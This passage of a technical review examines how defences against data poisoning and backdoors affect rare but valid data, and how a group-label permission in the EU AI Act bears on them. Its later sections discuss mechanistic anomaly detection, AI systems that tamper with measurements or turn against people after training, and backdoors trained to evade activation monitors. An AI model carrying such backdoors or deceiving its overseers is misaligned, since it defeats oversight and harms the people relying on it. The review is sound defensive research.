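Strict thresholds may also leave the group less protected. If a filter removes a larger share of a group's valid examples than of its poison, poison makes up more of the data that remains. In the earlier spectral signatures example, there were two valid minority images for every poisoned one before filtering, and only one for every two afterwards. This would help an attacker who wanted the model to fail on that minority. Rose and colleagues found that having fewer examples didn't by itself make a group easier to attack, which suggests some caution here. But they compared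 different groups and didn't test what happens when a filter shrinks one of them.

Sparing valid minority examples doesn't necessarily weaken security. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped the EPIc filter from ever deleting minority pictures, the backdoor's success rate was 0.1% on Waterbirds, the same as with the ordinary filter, and 0.3% on CelebA, up from 0.1%. However, the researchers knew which pictures really belonged to the minority, so the exemption didn't cover the poison. A defender who only raises a threshold would spare the poison along with the minority pictures.

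The dispute therefore depends largely on how easily an attacker can pass as a member of the group. Relabelling a photograph of a dark-haired man as "blond" takes almost no effort, so a looser threshold for blond men would be easy to exploit. Forging a scan that a hospital can match to a patient's record is harder. Where imitation is easy, a looser threshold needs a second check. A strict threshold is a poor substitute for that check, because it will remove mostly valid data if the score barely separates the group from the attacks.

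### Finding out who belongs to a group

All these criteria require knowing which group an example belongs to, at least for testing. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that developers often lack these labels because of privacy or cost. Shekhar and colleagues had no dialect labels for their tweets, so they used a language model to predict them and assigned a dialect only when the predicted probability was above 0.7. This leaves out writers whose dialect is unclear, and a detector may treat them differently from the writers it was tested on.

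People may also misreport their group because they fear discrimination. Ding and colleagues simulated this by changing the recorded group of some minority members, along with some of the features that usually go with it. The minority split into small clusters, which detectors tend to wrongly flag as outliers. False positive rates rose for the minority under all four detectors, including FairOD. A broad label such as "Asian" can hide similar clusters even when everyone reports it honestly.

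Fairness is even harder to ensure for groups defined by more than one attribute. FairOD can handle sex and race together by adding a penalty for each, but Shekhar and colleagues warn that this may not protect particular combinations of the two. They avoid treating every combination as its own group because many would be too small for stable training. Blond men are a similarly small group in CelebA. If men made up 40% of the photographs, flagging every blond man would add only about two percentage points to the flag rate for men, so a test that compared flag rates only by sex could easily miss the problem.

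Some group labels are also legally sensitive. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act was written to let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which keeps and extends the permission. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

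Article 4a covers the "special categories" of EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data only when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and only if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective.
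- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data wouldn't do.

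The new article also lets organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, process this data under the same conditions. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the obligations for many high-risk systems now start only in 2027 or 2028.

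The requirement of strict necessity was disputed. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for the processing of sensitive data to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. This privacy concern conflicts with the need for large calibration sets, because a defender has to collect sensitive data about hundreds of members of a small group to estimate its false positive rate reliably.

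These conditions seem to suit a one-off test better than a permanent group threshold. A developer could measure how often a filter flags members of an ethnic minority, correct the filter and delete the labels. A run-time detector with a separate threshold for that minority would need the ethnicity of everyone who sends an input, for as long as it operates. FairOD uses labels only in training, so it would be easier to reconcile with the duty to delete them. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to give the labels to an outside auditor.

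Many rare but valid inputs belong to no social group. A waterbird in a forest, an airliner in an unusual livery and a long but correct computer function have no protected characteristic, and luck egalitarianism gives no reason to treat them equally. The reason to keep them is to make the model accurate, though its mistakes may still harm people. Privacy law rarely prevents a developer from labelling such inputs, but the developer must first know that this kind of input exists.

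## Separating rare data from poison by learning behaviour, clustering and trusted examples

A rare but valid image, such as a photograph of a blond man, can have the same outlier score as a doctored one but affect training differently. A network may learn one sooner than the other, or deleting one may reduce its accuracy while deleting the other does not. Several defences look for such differences, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for rare data.

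### How quickly a network learns poison

A trigger is an easy shortcut, so a network might learn it before it learns what planes and birds look like. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested this by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recording the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster under all nine attacks, and under six it was close to zero after two passes through the data.

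Their defence, ABL, widens this gap and then uses it:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, keep the loss on each example from settling below a threshold γ, set to 0.5. If the loss ℓ falls below γ, training pushes it back up, so training minimises the average of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ. Poisoned examples tend to end up below the threshold anyway, because the network learns them so easily.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
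3. Train normally on the other examples while raising the loss on the isolated ones, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

ABL doesn't have to find every poisoned example, because weakening the link between the trigger and its target label on a few examples weakens it everywhere. Even when half of CIFAR-10 carried a simple patch trigger, isolating 1% of the images reduced attack success from 100% to 5%. Across ten attacks with less poison, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean images was about a percentage point higher than without the defence.

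ABL worked less well against a trigger that blends a second picture into the whole image. This attack still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble natural artefacts, which clean images can also contain.

Rare but valid examples are usually hard to learn, so ABL should rarely isolate them, which is an advantage over filters that delete outliers. But ABL isolates 1% of the data even if none is poisoned, then trains the network to get those examples wrong, which could do more damage than deleting them. On clean traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.4%, so errors rose by about 70%. The valid examples most at risk are probably those that share a conspicuous mark, such as airliners in a rare livery.

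Other experiments suggest that networks learn poison late. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran JTT on Waterbirds, JTT's deliberately limited first model misclassified nearly all the pictures with a trigger. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, but note that it covered only one simple kind of attack. A defence that assumes networks learn poison late would delete the examples that the network still gets wrong after brief training.

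The amount of poison may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues poisoned 5,000 images, while the Waterbirds attack used about 48. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster when a larger share of the data is poisoned.

A simple linear classifier shows why the amount matters. Suppose that a share q of the training examples carry a feature, always with the same label, and that their other features favour a different label by a margin m. The classifier starts with a weight of zero on the shared feature. Under gradient descent with step size η, that weight grows by at most ηq per step. If the other weights stay the same, the classifier needs at least

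m/(ηq)

steps before it gives these examples their recorded label. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% multiplies this minimum by ten.

The formula applies to both white squares and blond men. In CelebA, a blond man's other features favour "not blond", because most men in the collection aren't blond. A network may still learn the squares sooner than a valid group of the same size, since every square is identical and hair varies. But an attacker can slow this down by planting fewer examples, and Li and colleagues note that some attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed with only 50 or 100. A defender who treats slow learning as suspicious will therefore delete valid minority examples, and looking for fast learning instead may miss a small attack.

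### Atypical examples and wrong labels

Researchers who clean up datasets face a similar problem, because a network is slow to learn both unusual examples and mislabelled ones. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) compares examples by their loss throughout training instead of at one moment. The developer prepares small sets of examples from known categories, such as typical, atypical and mislabelled, and records their loss curves. The method then assigns every other example to the category whose curves are most like its own.

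*A Tale of Two Long Tails* (2021) makes the curves differ more by using augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as cropped or mirrored images. Without augmentation, the network gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of atypical and noisy examples, and the overlap grew as training went on. Ordinary augmentation separated the two much better. Augmenting only the examples the network was uncertain about worked best in both datasets.

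This is probably because altered copies of an unusual bird still show the bird with its correct label, which gives the network more chances to learn it. Altered copies of a mislabelled picture contain no pattern that fits the label, so the network can only memorise them.

Both papers study accidental noise rather than an attacker's examples, so their results may not carry over to poisoning. A dirty-label poisoned picture has a wrong label, but its trigger supplies a rule that predicts that label. If a cropped copy still contains the white square, the network gets another chance to learn the rule and the picture should behave like an atypical one, but if the crop removes the square, only a mislabelled picture remains. The result would therefore depend on the trigger's position and the kind of augmentation. Li and colleagues switched augmentation off when they created their backdoored models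 because it weakens backdoors, so the effect is probably real for some triggers. An attacker could spread the trigger across the whole picture or use clean-label poison instead.

A defender could also make poisoned examples and add their curve to the reference curves of *Metadata Archaeology*. But that curve would depend on how many examples the defender made and which trigger they carried, and the attacker may have used a different number and a different trigger.

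### Comparing the data with trusted examples

Some methods use a trusted set of normal examples to influence training as well as to measure distances. *Towards a Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, confusion training. The defender gives the trusted examples random labels and trains a network on them and the suspicious data. The random labels disrupt the links between ordinary features and their labels, so the network fits clean examples poorly. The link between the trigger and the attacker's label remains intact because the trusted set contains no triggers. The defender flags the examples that the network still fits.

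ASSET, by Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), trains a network to have a low loss on the trusted set and a high loss on the suspicious data. These two objectives roughly cancel out for clean examples, which occur in both. Poisoned examples occur only in the suspicious data, so their loss rises, which makes them detectable.

Neither procedure has a step that distinguishes poison from a valid group missing from the trusted set. If the trusted set contains no blond men, confusion training doesn't disrupt features that only blond men have, and the network may keep fitting their photographs. ASSET raises the loss on these photographs, and nothing directly offsets that rise. Such gaps in the trusted set may be one reason ASSET flagged more than half of the harmless images in some of Lin and colleagues' tests on unevenly distributed digits.

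The chance that a random trusted set of n examples contains no member of a group with share p is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Size of the trusted set | Chance of missing a 1% group | Chance of missing a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 5% |

Data usually contains more than one small group. If there are ten groups of 1% each, a random set of 100 examples has about a 1% chance of including at least one from every group. One example may also be too few to represent a varied group. To have a 95% chance of including at least ten members of a 1% group, the defender needs a trusted set of about 1,570 examples.

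A balanced trusted set, with the same number of examples from every group, avoids this waste. Ten examples from each of 100 groups make only 1,000 in total, however rare the groups are. The work is in finding the examples and checking that they are clean, and it grows quickly when groups overlap and each combination needs its own examples. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, which would need 10,240 examples, and some combinations may have fewer than ten examples in the data.

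Balancing the set lowers the Mahalanobis distance scores of a small group's members, but also those of poison that resembles them. It also protects only the groups the defender has thought of. A developer who balances by sex and hair colour may still have no photographs of people with a facial difference.

### Honest minorities as clusters

In federated learning, the server can't see the clients' data, but it can check whether other clients sent updates similar to an unusual one. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) observe that when clients hold different proportions of each class, defences often flag honest outliers and miss carefully crafted malicious updates.

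Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) try to avoid this in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning on Non-i.i.d. Data*. They assume that honest clients from a minority send updates that resemble one another, while an attacker's update stands alone. They propose three ways of using this:

- **Microaggregation** asks clients to declare attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity, and forms groups of at least k similar clients. The server trains a model for each group and rejects updates that are outliers within their own group.
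- **A Gaussian mixture** describes all the updates with three bell-shaped clusters instead of one, and rejects updates that are improbable under all of them.
- **DBSCAN**, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense regions of any shape. It rejects updates that have too few neighbours and aren't next to one that has enough.

They compared these with a baseline that rejects updates too far from the overall average. Each of three datasets had one attacker, who had flipped labels. The table gives the number of honest minority updates rejected over 100 rounds, with the percentage this represents if every client took part in every round:

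| Data and minority | Baseline | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records, Black people | 183 (9.6%) | 102 (5.4%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) |
| Olympic athletes, South and South-East Asians | 385 (13.3%) | 213 (7.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) |
| Bank customers, divorced people | 271 (14.3%) | 158 (8.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

Microaggregation reduced these errors by 42% to 45%. The paper's tables don't show how often each method rejected the attacker, so some of the improvement could come from rejecting fewer updates overall. However, the attacker's accuracy remained well below that of honest clients.

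The set-up favoured the assumption in two ways. The minorities were large, with 19 of 50 clients in two datasets and 29 of 90 in the other. Many minority clients must also have held the same people's records. In the bank data, 19 clients held 1,500 records of divorced people each, or 28,500 in total, but the dataset contains only 5,207 such records. Clients with copies of the same records will send similar updates, and real hospitals or phones would have less in common.

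Coordinated attackers can defeat the assumption. In one setting, DBSCAN required five updates close together to form a dense region. Five attackers who send nearly identical updates would meet this requirement, and the server would accept them as a minority. The server would reject the updates of an honest minority of four or fewer as noise unless they happened to be close to a larger cluster. Raising the requirement makes collusion harder but excludes more small groups.

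Microaggregation has similar weaknesses. With groups of three, two attackers who declare the same attributes as an honest client could outnumber that client in their group. A client with unique attributes ends up in a group of dissimilar clients, where its update may again look like an outlier. Singh and colleagues say that the group size k must be large enough to make collusion unlikely, but accuracy was better with groups of three than with groups of five. They leave defences against collusion for later work.

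Some defences instead treat similarity as suspicious. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, FoolsGold, which looks for updates that are too similar, on the assumption that attackers work together. FoolsGold could therefore mistake an honest minority with similar updates for a group of attackers. A server that sees only five similar updates can't tell from their similarity whether they come from attackers or an honest minority.

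GShield learns what honest updates look like during an initial "safe" period, when it assumes no attackers are present. In each safe round, it compares the clients' last-layer updates and divides them into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within it. Later, it rejects any client whose similarity score lies too many standard deviations from that mean.

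If the assumption about the safe period is correct, every client that GShield excludes during it is honest. The clustering always produces two groups, so GShield excludes some clients in every safe round, and clients with unusual data are the most likely to be excluded. The profile of normal behaviour then leaves them out, just as a trusted set can leave out a rare group.

GShield protected the classes under attack when data was spread unevenly across 50 clients. On network traffic, with five safe rounds and a quarter of the clients malicious, the shared model recognised 77% of examples from the attacked class, compared with less than 1% under four other defences. On pictures of clothing, the figure was 92%, compared with 81% to 89%. Sameera and colleagues mainly report this recall and an overall F1 score, neither of which measures how many honest clients GShield excluded.

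### Measuring what an update adds

A server with its own labelled test set can judge an update by its usefulness instead of its company. An honest client with unusual data should make the shared model better at something, even if nobody else sends a similar update. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, turn this idea into a score for each client d:

S(d) = Σₖ [max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄ₖ − Lₖ,d)/MADₖ + C · s₁].

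Here Lₖ,d is the loss of the client's model on test examples with label k, L̄ₖ is the average of this loss over all clients, and L̄ is the average over the whole test set. MADₖ measures the typical deviation from the average. The term with the maximum gives extra weight to labels on which the clients' models do badly. The constants s₁ and C are both 3. The server starts s₂ at 3 and adjusts it to minimise the loss on the test set, then weights each client's update by the score.

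Suppose that there are ten labels and that the average loss on one of them is twice the overall average. With s₂ at 3, progress on that label counts 2³ = 8 times as much as progress on an ordinary label. A client that is average everywhere scores 90. A client that is one typical deviation better on an ordinary label scores 93, and one that is equally far ahead on the neglected label scores 114. A client three deviations worse than average on every ordinary label gets nothing for those labels. (The version in the experiments also rewards a low overall loss.)

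The test set was balanced across labels, and about ten images per label were enough against the attacks in the study. FedVal also kept working when 80% of the clients were malicious, which would defeat any method that treats the largest cluster as honest.

FedVal greatly improved results on rare data. In a collection of handwritten characters, each digit had about four times as many examples as each letter. Accuracy on lower-case letters, the rarest kind, was 32% with plain averaging and 53% with FedVal. In a CIFAR-10 test, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Most other methods produced a shared model with near-zero accuracy on those classes, while the FedVal model learned to recognise them. In income data, recall for under-represented groups, meaning the share of their positive cases that the model found, rose from 19% to 50%. For this result, Valadi and colleagues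 added each group's recall to the score, so the server needed to know the groups in its test set.

These fairness tests don't appear to have included any attackers, so they don't show that FedVal can help a rare group while an attacker imitates it. The paper's "backdoor" attack also had no trigger. The malicious clients labelled horses as deer, and the success rate was the share of ordinary horse pictures that the model classified as deer, so a test set that includes horses reveals the damage directly.

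By contrast, a model backdoored with a real trigger stays accurate on clean inputs, so an attacker's update can score as well as an honest one if the test set contains no triggered examples. For the same reason, FedVal penalises groups missing from the test set only mildly. A client whose update only improves recognition of such a group gets no credit for it, but keeps its baseline score unless the update makes other predictions worse.

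In *RAB2-DEF*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2026) try to catch triggers by comparing how the clients' models reach their answers. The server gives each model the same test images, calculates which pixels matter most for each prediction, and measures how closely each client's map of these pixels resembles the others'. A client with a very different map may have a model that relies on the wrong parts of the image, even if its answers are right.

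The server rejects a client if its similarity falls short of the best client's by more than

(ln 4 + 1.5 ln 3)/λ ≈ 3.03/λ,

where 1/λ is the average shortfall. This cut-off adapts to the clients, so the server needn't guess how many are malicious. But it comes from an assumption that the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, and under that distribution 4.8% of clients would exceed it even if all of them were honest.

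A 2024 version of the paper reports how often the defence rejected "poor clients", its term for honest clients with a skewed selection of data. It compares RAB2-DEF with an earlier method, DDaBA, which ranks clients by accuracy. These are the results under a backdoor attack:

| | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clients rejected per round, DDaBA | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
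| Poor clients rejected per round, RAB2-DEF | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Attackers rejected per round, DDaBA | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.39 |
| Attackers rejected per round, RAB2-DEF | 4.65 | 4.35 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, DDaBA | 27.4% | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| Attack success, RAB2-DEF | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

RAB2-DEF rejected more attackers and fewer honest clients than DDaBA, which a looser threshold alone couldn't have achieved. This is some of the best evidence that a different measurement can separate attackers from honest clients. However, DDaBA is a weak baseline here because it was designed for attacks that damage accuracy. Taking the median of the updates already reduced attack success to about 2%, but the comparison of rejected clients didn't include the median.

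The study also reports much higher accuracy for poor clients under RAB2-DEF, for example 85% instead of 70% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap arises because Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assumed that a rejected client keeps using its own local model, although a server could reject an update and still send that client the shared model.

RAB2-DEF still looks for outliers, but among explanations instead of updates. The poor clients in its tests had unusual mixtures of familiar data, so their models could use mostly the same pixels as other clients' models. If a client had an unfamiliar kind of image, its model might use different pixels, and its explanation map could then look as unusual as an attacker's.

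### Filtering within each group

A developer who holds the training data can combine outlier scores, group labels and a validation set, which is a separate collection of clean examples for checking a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, do this in a method called Robust Fair Classification (RFC). They divide the data by class and by a sensitive attribute such as sex, and then repeat these steps:

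1. In each subgroup, find the direction in which the examples vary most, as spectral signatures does for a whole class.
2. Propose two sets for deletion, one from each end of that direction, with roughly the most extreme 10% of the subgroup in each.
3. Retrain the classifier without each proposed set in turn.
4. Delete the set whose removal gives the best result on the validation set. The result is the accuracy minus a penalty if the groups' true positive rates differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

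The assumption is that poison may look normal for its class but unusual for its subgroup. Dividing the data also makes concentrated poison easier to find. RFC comes with a theorem for clean data that follows a Gaussian distribution and has K times as many clean examples as poisoned ones. It guarantees that the poison has a higher average squared score if the two means are more than

(K + 1)/√(K − 1)

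standard deviations apart. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the required distance is about 10. If the attacker has put all 100 into a subgroup with 1,000 clean members, it falls to 3.7.

Xu and colleagues tested RFC on the Adult census data against an attack designed to harm classifiers that meet a fairness constraint. With 15% poison in the records of women, accuracy was 68.6% without a defence, 76.5% with a filter that ignores groups, and 80.0% with RFC. With 10% poison in the records of men, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was about 20 percentage points without a defence and 5 with RFC.

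The validation set gives RFC some protection against deleting valuable data, because a deletion that makes the classifier worse is unlikely to be chosen. But RFC deletes one of the proposed sets in every round, even if none contains poison. On clean census data, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%.

The protection is weakest for the smallest groups. If a validation set contains 20 women who earn more than $50,000, misclassifying one of them lowers the group's true positive rate by 5 percentage points, which is the whole tolerance in the census experiment, so chance could decide which set RFC deletes. The experiments don't test this case properly. Hispanic people were by far the smallest of the three groups in COMPAS, a collection of US criminal justice records, but Xu and colleagues never placed poison among them. The experiments also covered only linear classifiers.

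RFC can't protect a rare kind of example within a subgroup either, unless the validation set contains it. If 3% of the women in the census data had an unusual but valid career history, they could define the direction of greatest variation among women. Deleting them would lower accuracy only on people like them, who might be missing from the validation set.

Deleting a backdoor's poisoned examples may not improve validation accuracy at all, but the developer could still use a balanced validation set to rule out harmful deletions. Retraining without a suspicious cluster should lower accuracy on a minority if the cluster contains many of its valid examples, and should make little difference if it contains only poison. If the cluster contains both, as GEORGE's smallest cluster did on Waterbirds, the developer could learn from the validation set that deleting it would do harm, but not which pictures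 carried the white square.

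## Looking at how the model reaches its answer

GEORGE's smallest Waterbirds cluster mixed doctored pictures with valid pictures of waterbirds on land. A backdoored classifier probably labels the doctored pictures by their white square and the valid ones by the bird. A detector that could recognise which feature the classifier used might catch the doctored pictures without flagging the valid ones.

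### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing the theory behind it. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". Unusual here is relative to a trusted set of inputs, on which the model is assumed to behave normally. The detector must classify all other inputs as normal or anomalous. It may also learn from untrusted inputs, but without knowing which are anomalous.

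Jenner is mainly concerned with AI systems that tamper with measurements to make results look good, or that behave well in training and turn against people later. Backdoors are easier to study because researchers know which inputs contain the trigger.

An ideal detector of this kind would treat inputs as follows:

| | The model uses a familiar mechanism | The model uses an unfamiliar mechanism |
|---|---|---|
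| Ordinary input | Pass: a typical photograph of a landbird | Flag: the same photograph with a white square that decides the answer |
| Unusual input | Pass: a waterbird in a forest, recognised by its beak and feet | Flag: a valid question in a language missing from the trusted set |

An outlier score on activations may flag a photograph of a waterbird in a forest, because activations also encode the background. An ideal mechanistic detector would ignore a background that had no effect on the model's answer. It would also flag a white-square trigger in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

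The term "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition, as Jenner acknowledges. ARC is trying to formalise the "reasons" for an output with what it calls heuristic arguments. Practical detectors have to use something they can measure instead.

### Legitimate mechanisms that a model seldom uses

The question in an unfamiliar language is the difficult case. Suppose a model answers a medical question in Swahili and the trusted set is entirely in English. The model may use the same medical knowledge as it would in English, but it also needs parts that read and write Swahili, which no trusted input uses. A detector that worked exactly as intended would raise a false alarm, because this mechanism is unusual relative to the trusted set even though it is the right one for the question.

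One strategy that Jenner describes inherently has this problem. The detector flags a new input if it can find an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on every trusted input but not on the new one. An explanation that covers only how the model processes English would fit the whole trusted set but fail on the Swahili question. Adding Swahili examples to the trusted set would rule out that explanation, but another might still fail on an unusual dialect.

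Jenner also suggests testing detectors on "natural mechanism distinction", where the behaviour to be flagged already exists in an ordinary pretrained model. A detector that does well on this test can tell legitimate mechanisms apart, so it could raise more false alarms for rare groups. Keenan and colleagues list memorisation among the behaviours these detectors might pick out, and Feldman's long-tail argument implies that models have to memorise some rare examples to get them right.

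Looking at how a model reaches its answer should therefore help with rare inputs that it handles like common ones, but may not help with those it handles separately. Experiments are needed to measure how many rare inputs fall into each category.

### Easy and hard questions for "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, models trained on addition learned to add one to the first digit of the sum when they saw Bob, so they would answer 36 for 12 + 14. The team fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

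The trusted set contained only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both are harder than anything in the trusted set, but only Bob's involve the faulty rule, so Alice's hard questions stand in for rare but valid inputs. In some tasks, questions count as hard if they are about obscure things, such as small cities or books that few readers have rated.

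The detector used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. At each layer, a probe estimated whether the statement in the question was true. The detector then computed the Mahalanobis distance of these estimates from those for Alice's easy questions. The estimates leave out much of what activations encode, such as the topic, so the detector should be less sensitive to rare subjects.

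The detector's average AUROC was 0.94. The models seem to represent truth in a similar way for easy and hard questions, which may explain why hard questions didn't cause more detection errors. The best kind of probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, still distinguished true from false on Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.79, even though the model's own answers there followed Bob's rule.

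Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that a detector could do well on the test by flagging prompts without the name Alice, because every normal prompt contained it. Such a detector would be responding to the input, not to the model's reasoning. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others of each kind. With the same detector and the same base model, Mistral 7B, the new names made detection worse or no better in every task except modular addition.

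The table compares the original test, using logistic regression probes, with the results of Johnston and colleagues for two base models. They tried many detectors, so the table gives both the average and the best AUROC:

| Task | Original test | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.85 | – | – | – | – |
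| Book authors | 0.78 | – | – | – | – |
| City populations | – | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
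| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Most did well on arithmetic, but results on other subjects ranged from excellent to no better than guessing. The columns for the best detector overstate what a defender could expect, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

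Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to treat Bob's hard questions differently in the tasks on hemispheres, science and implication, so there was nothing to detect. In the original test, the models also had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors. But Llama did learn his mistakes about city populations and sentiment, and the average detector still performed at about chance on those tasks.

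The science and population tasks accidentally tested a more extreme kind of rare input. In both, nearly all the trusted questions had the answer "true", and nearly all of Alice's hard ones had the answer "false". On Mistral, the average AUROC for science was only 0.52, and Johnston and colleagues think that the imbalance may have contributed to this poor result. But the average for populations was 0.91, so a detector can still work when valid answers are almost absent from the trusted set.

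They also tried features closer to the model's reasons for an answer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, they estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" or "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. With the same scoring rule, these features reached an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.73 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for plain activations. The features sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed, but simply combining the two didn't raise the average.

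The modular addition results on Mistral are another reason for caution. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.88, even though the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob. The detectors may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to a different way of reaching the answer.

Detectors did better when they could also learn from the test questions, without being told which were Bob's. The best of these used the quantum entropy score from SPECTRE and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A detector can learn what hard inputs look like from a batch of unlabelled questions, but a defender who screens each input as it arrives doesn't have such a batch.

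A high AUROC in these tests also doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate for hard questions. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, her hard questions between 5 and 6, and Bob's hard questions between 8 and 9. The AUROC for separating Alice's hard questions from Bob's is 1, but a defender who has only the easy questions might set the threshold at 4 and flag every hard question Alice asks. Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. They don't report how many of Alice's hard questions a threshold based on the easy ones would flag, which a defender would need to know.

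Even with a well-chosen threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can miss many of Bob's hard questions. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that flags 1% of Alice's hard questions would catch about 45% of Bob's. At an AUROC of 0.82, which plain Mahalanobis distance reached on Mistral with the new names, it would catch about 15%.

### Watching what happens when the parameters change

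Keenan and colleagues look for the reason behind an answer in a model's parameters. If two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, a small change to those parts should affect the model's performance on both. Their method, called functional attribution, has four steps:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every new one, whether or not it is correct.
2. Change the parameters slightly and partly at random, hundreds of times or more, while keeping them close to their trained values and the loss on a separate clean sample low.
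3. After each change, measure the loss on every recorded answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses of a new input rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

In its simplest form, the score of a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)),

where ℓ is the loss on the recorded answer, w is the changing set of parameters and corr is the correlation over all the changes. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't explain the answer, so the detector flags it. For image classifiers, a second version averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average.

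The method did well against backdoors in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs, alongside those of four detectors that use activations:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
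| A fixed marker, with training to hide it from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second backdoor is the best evidence for looking at mechanisms. A software engineer's biography is an ordinary input, and Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, but functional attribution detected that the model was processing it differently. Part of the signal may have come from the answer itself, however, because all three backdoors produced the same hostile sentence and the score measures the loss on the model's own output.

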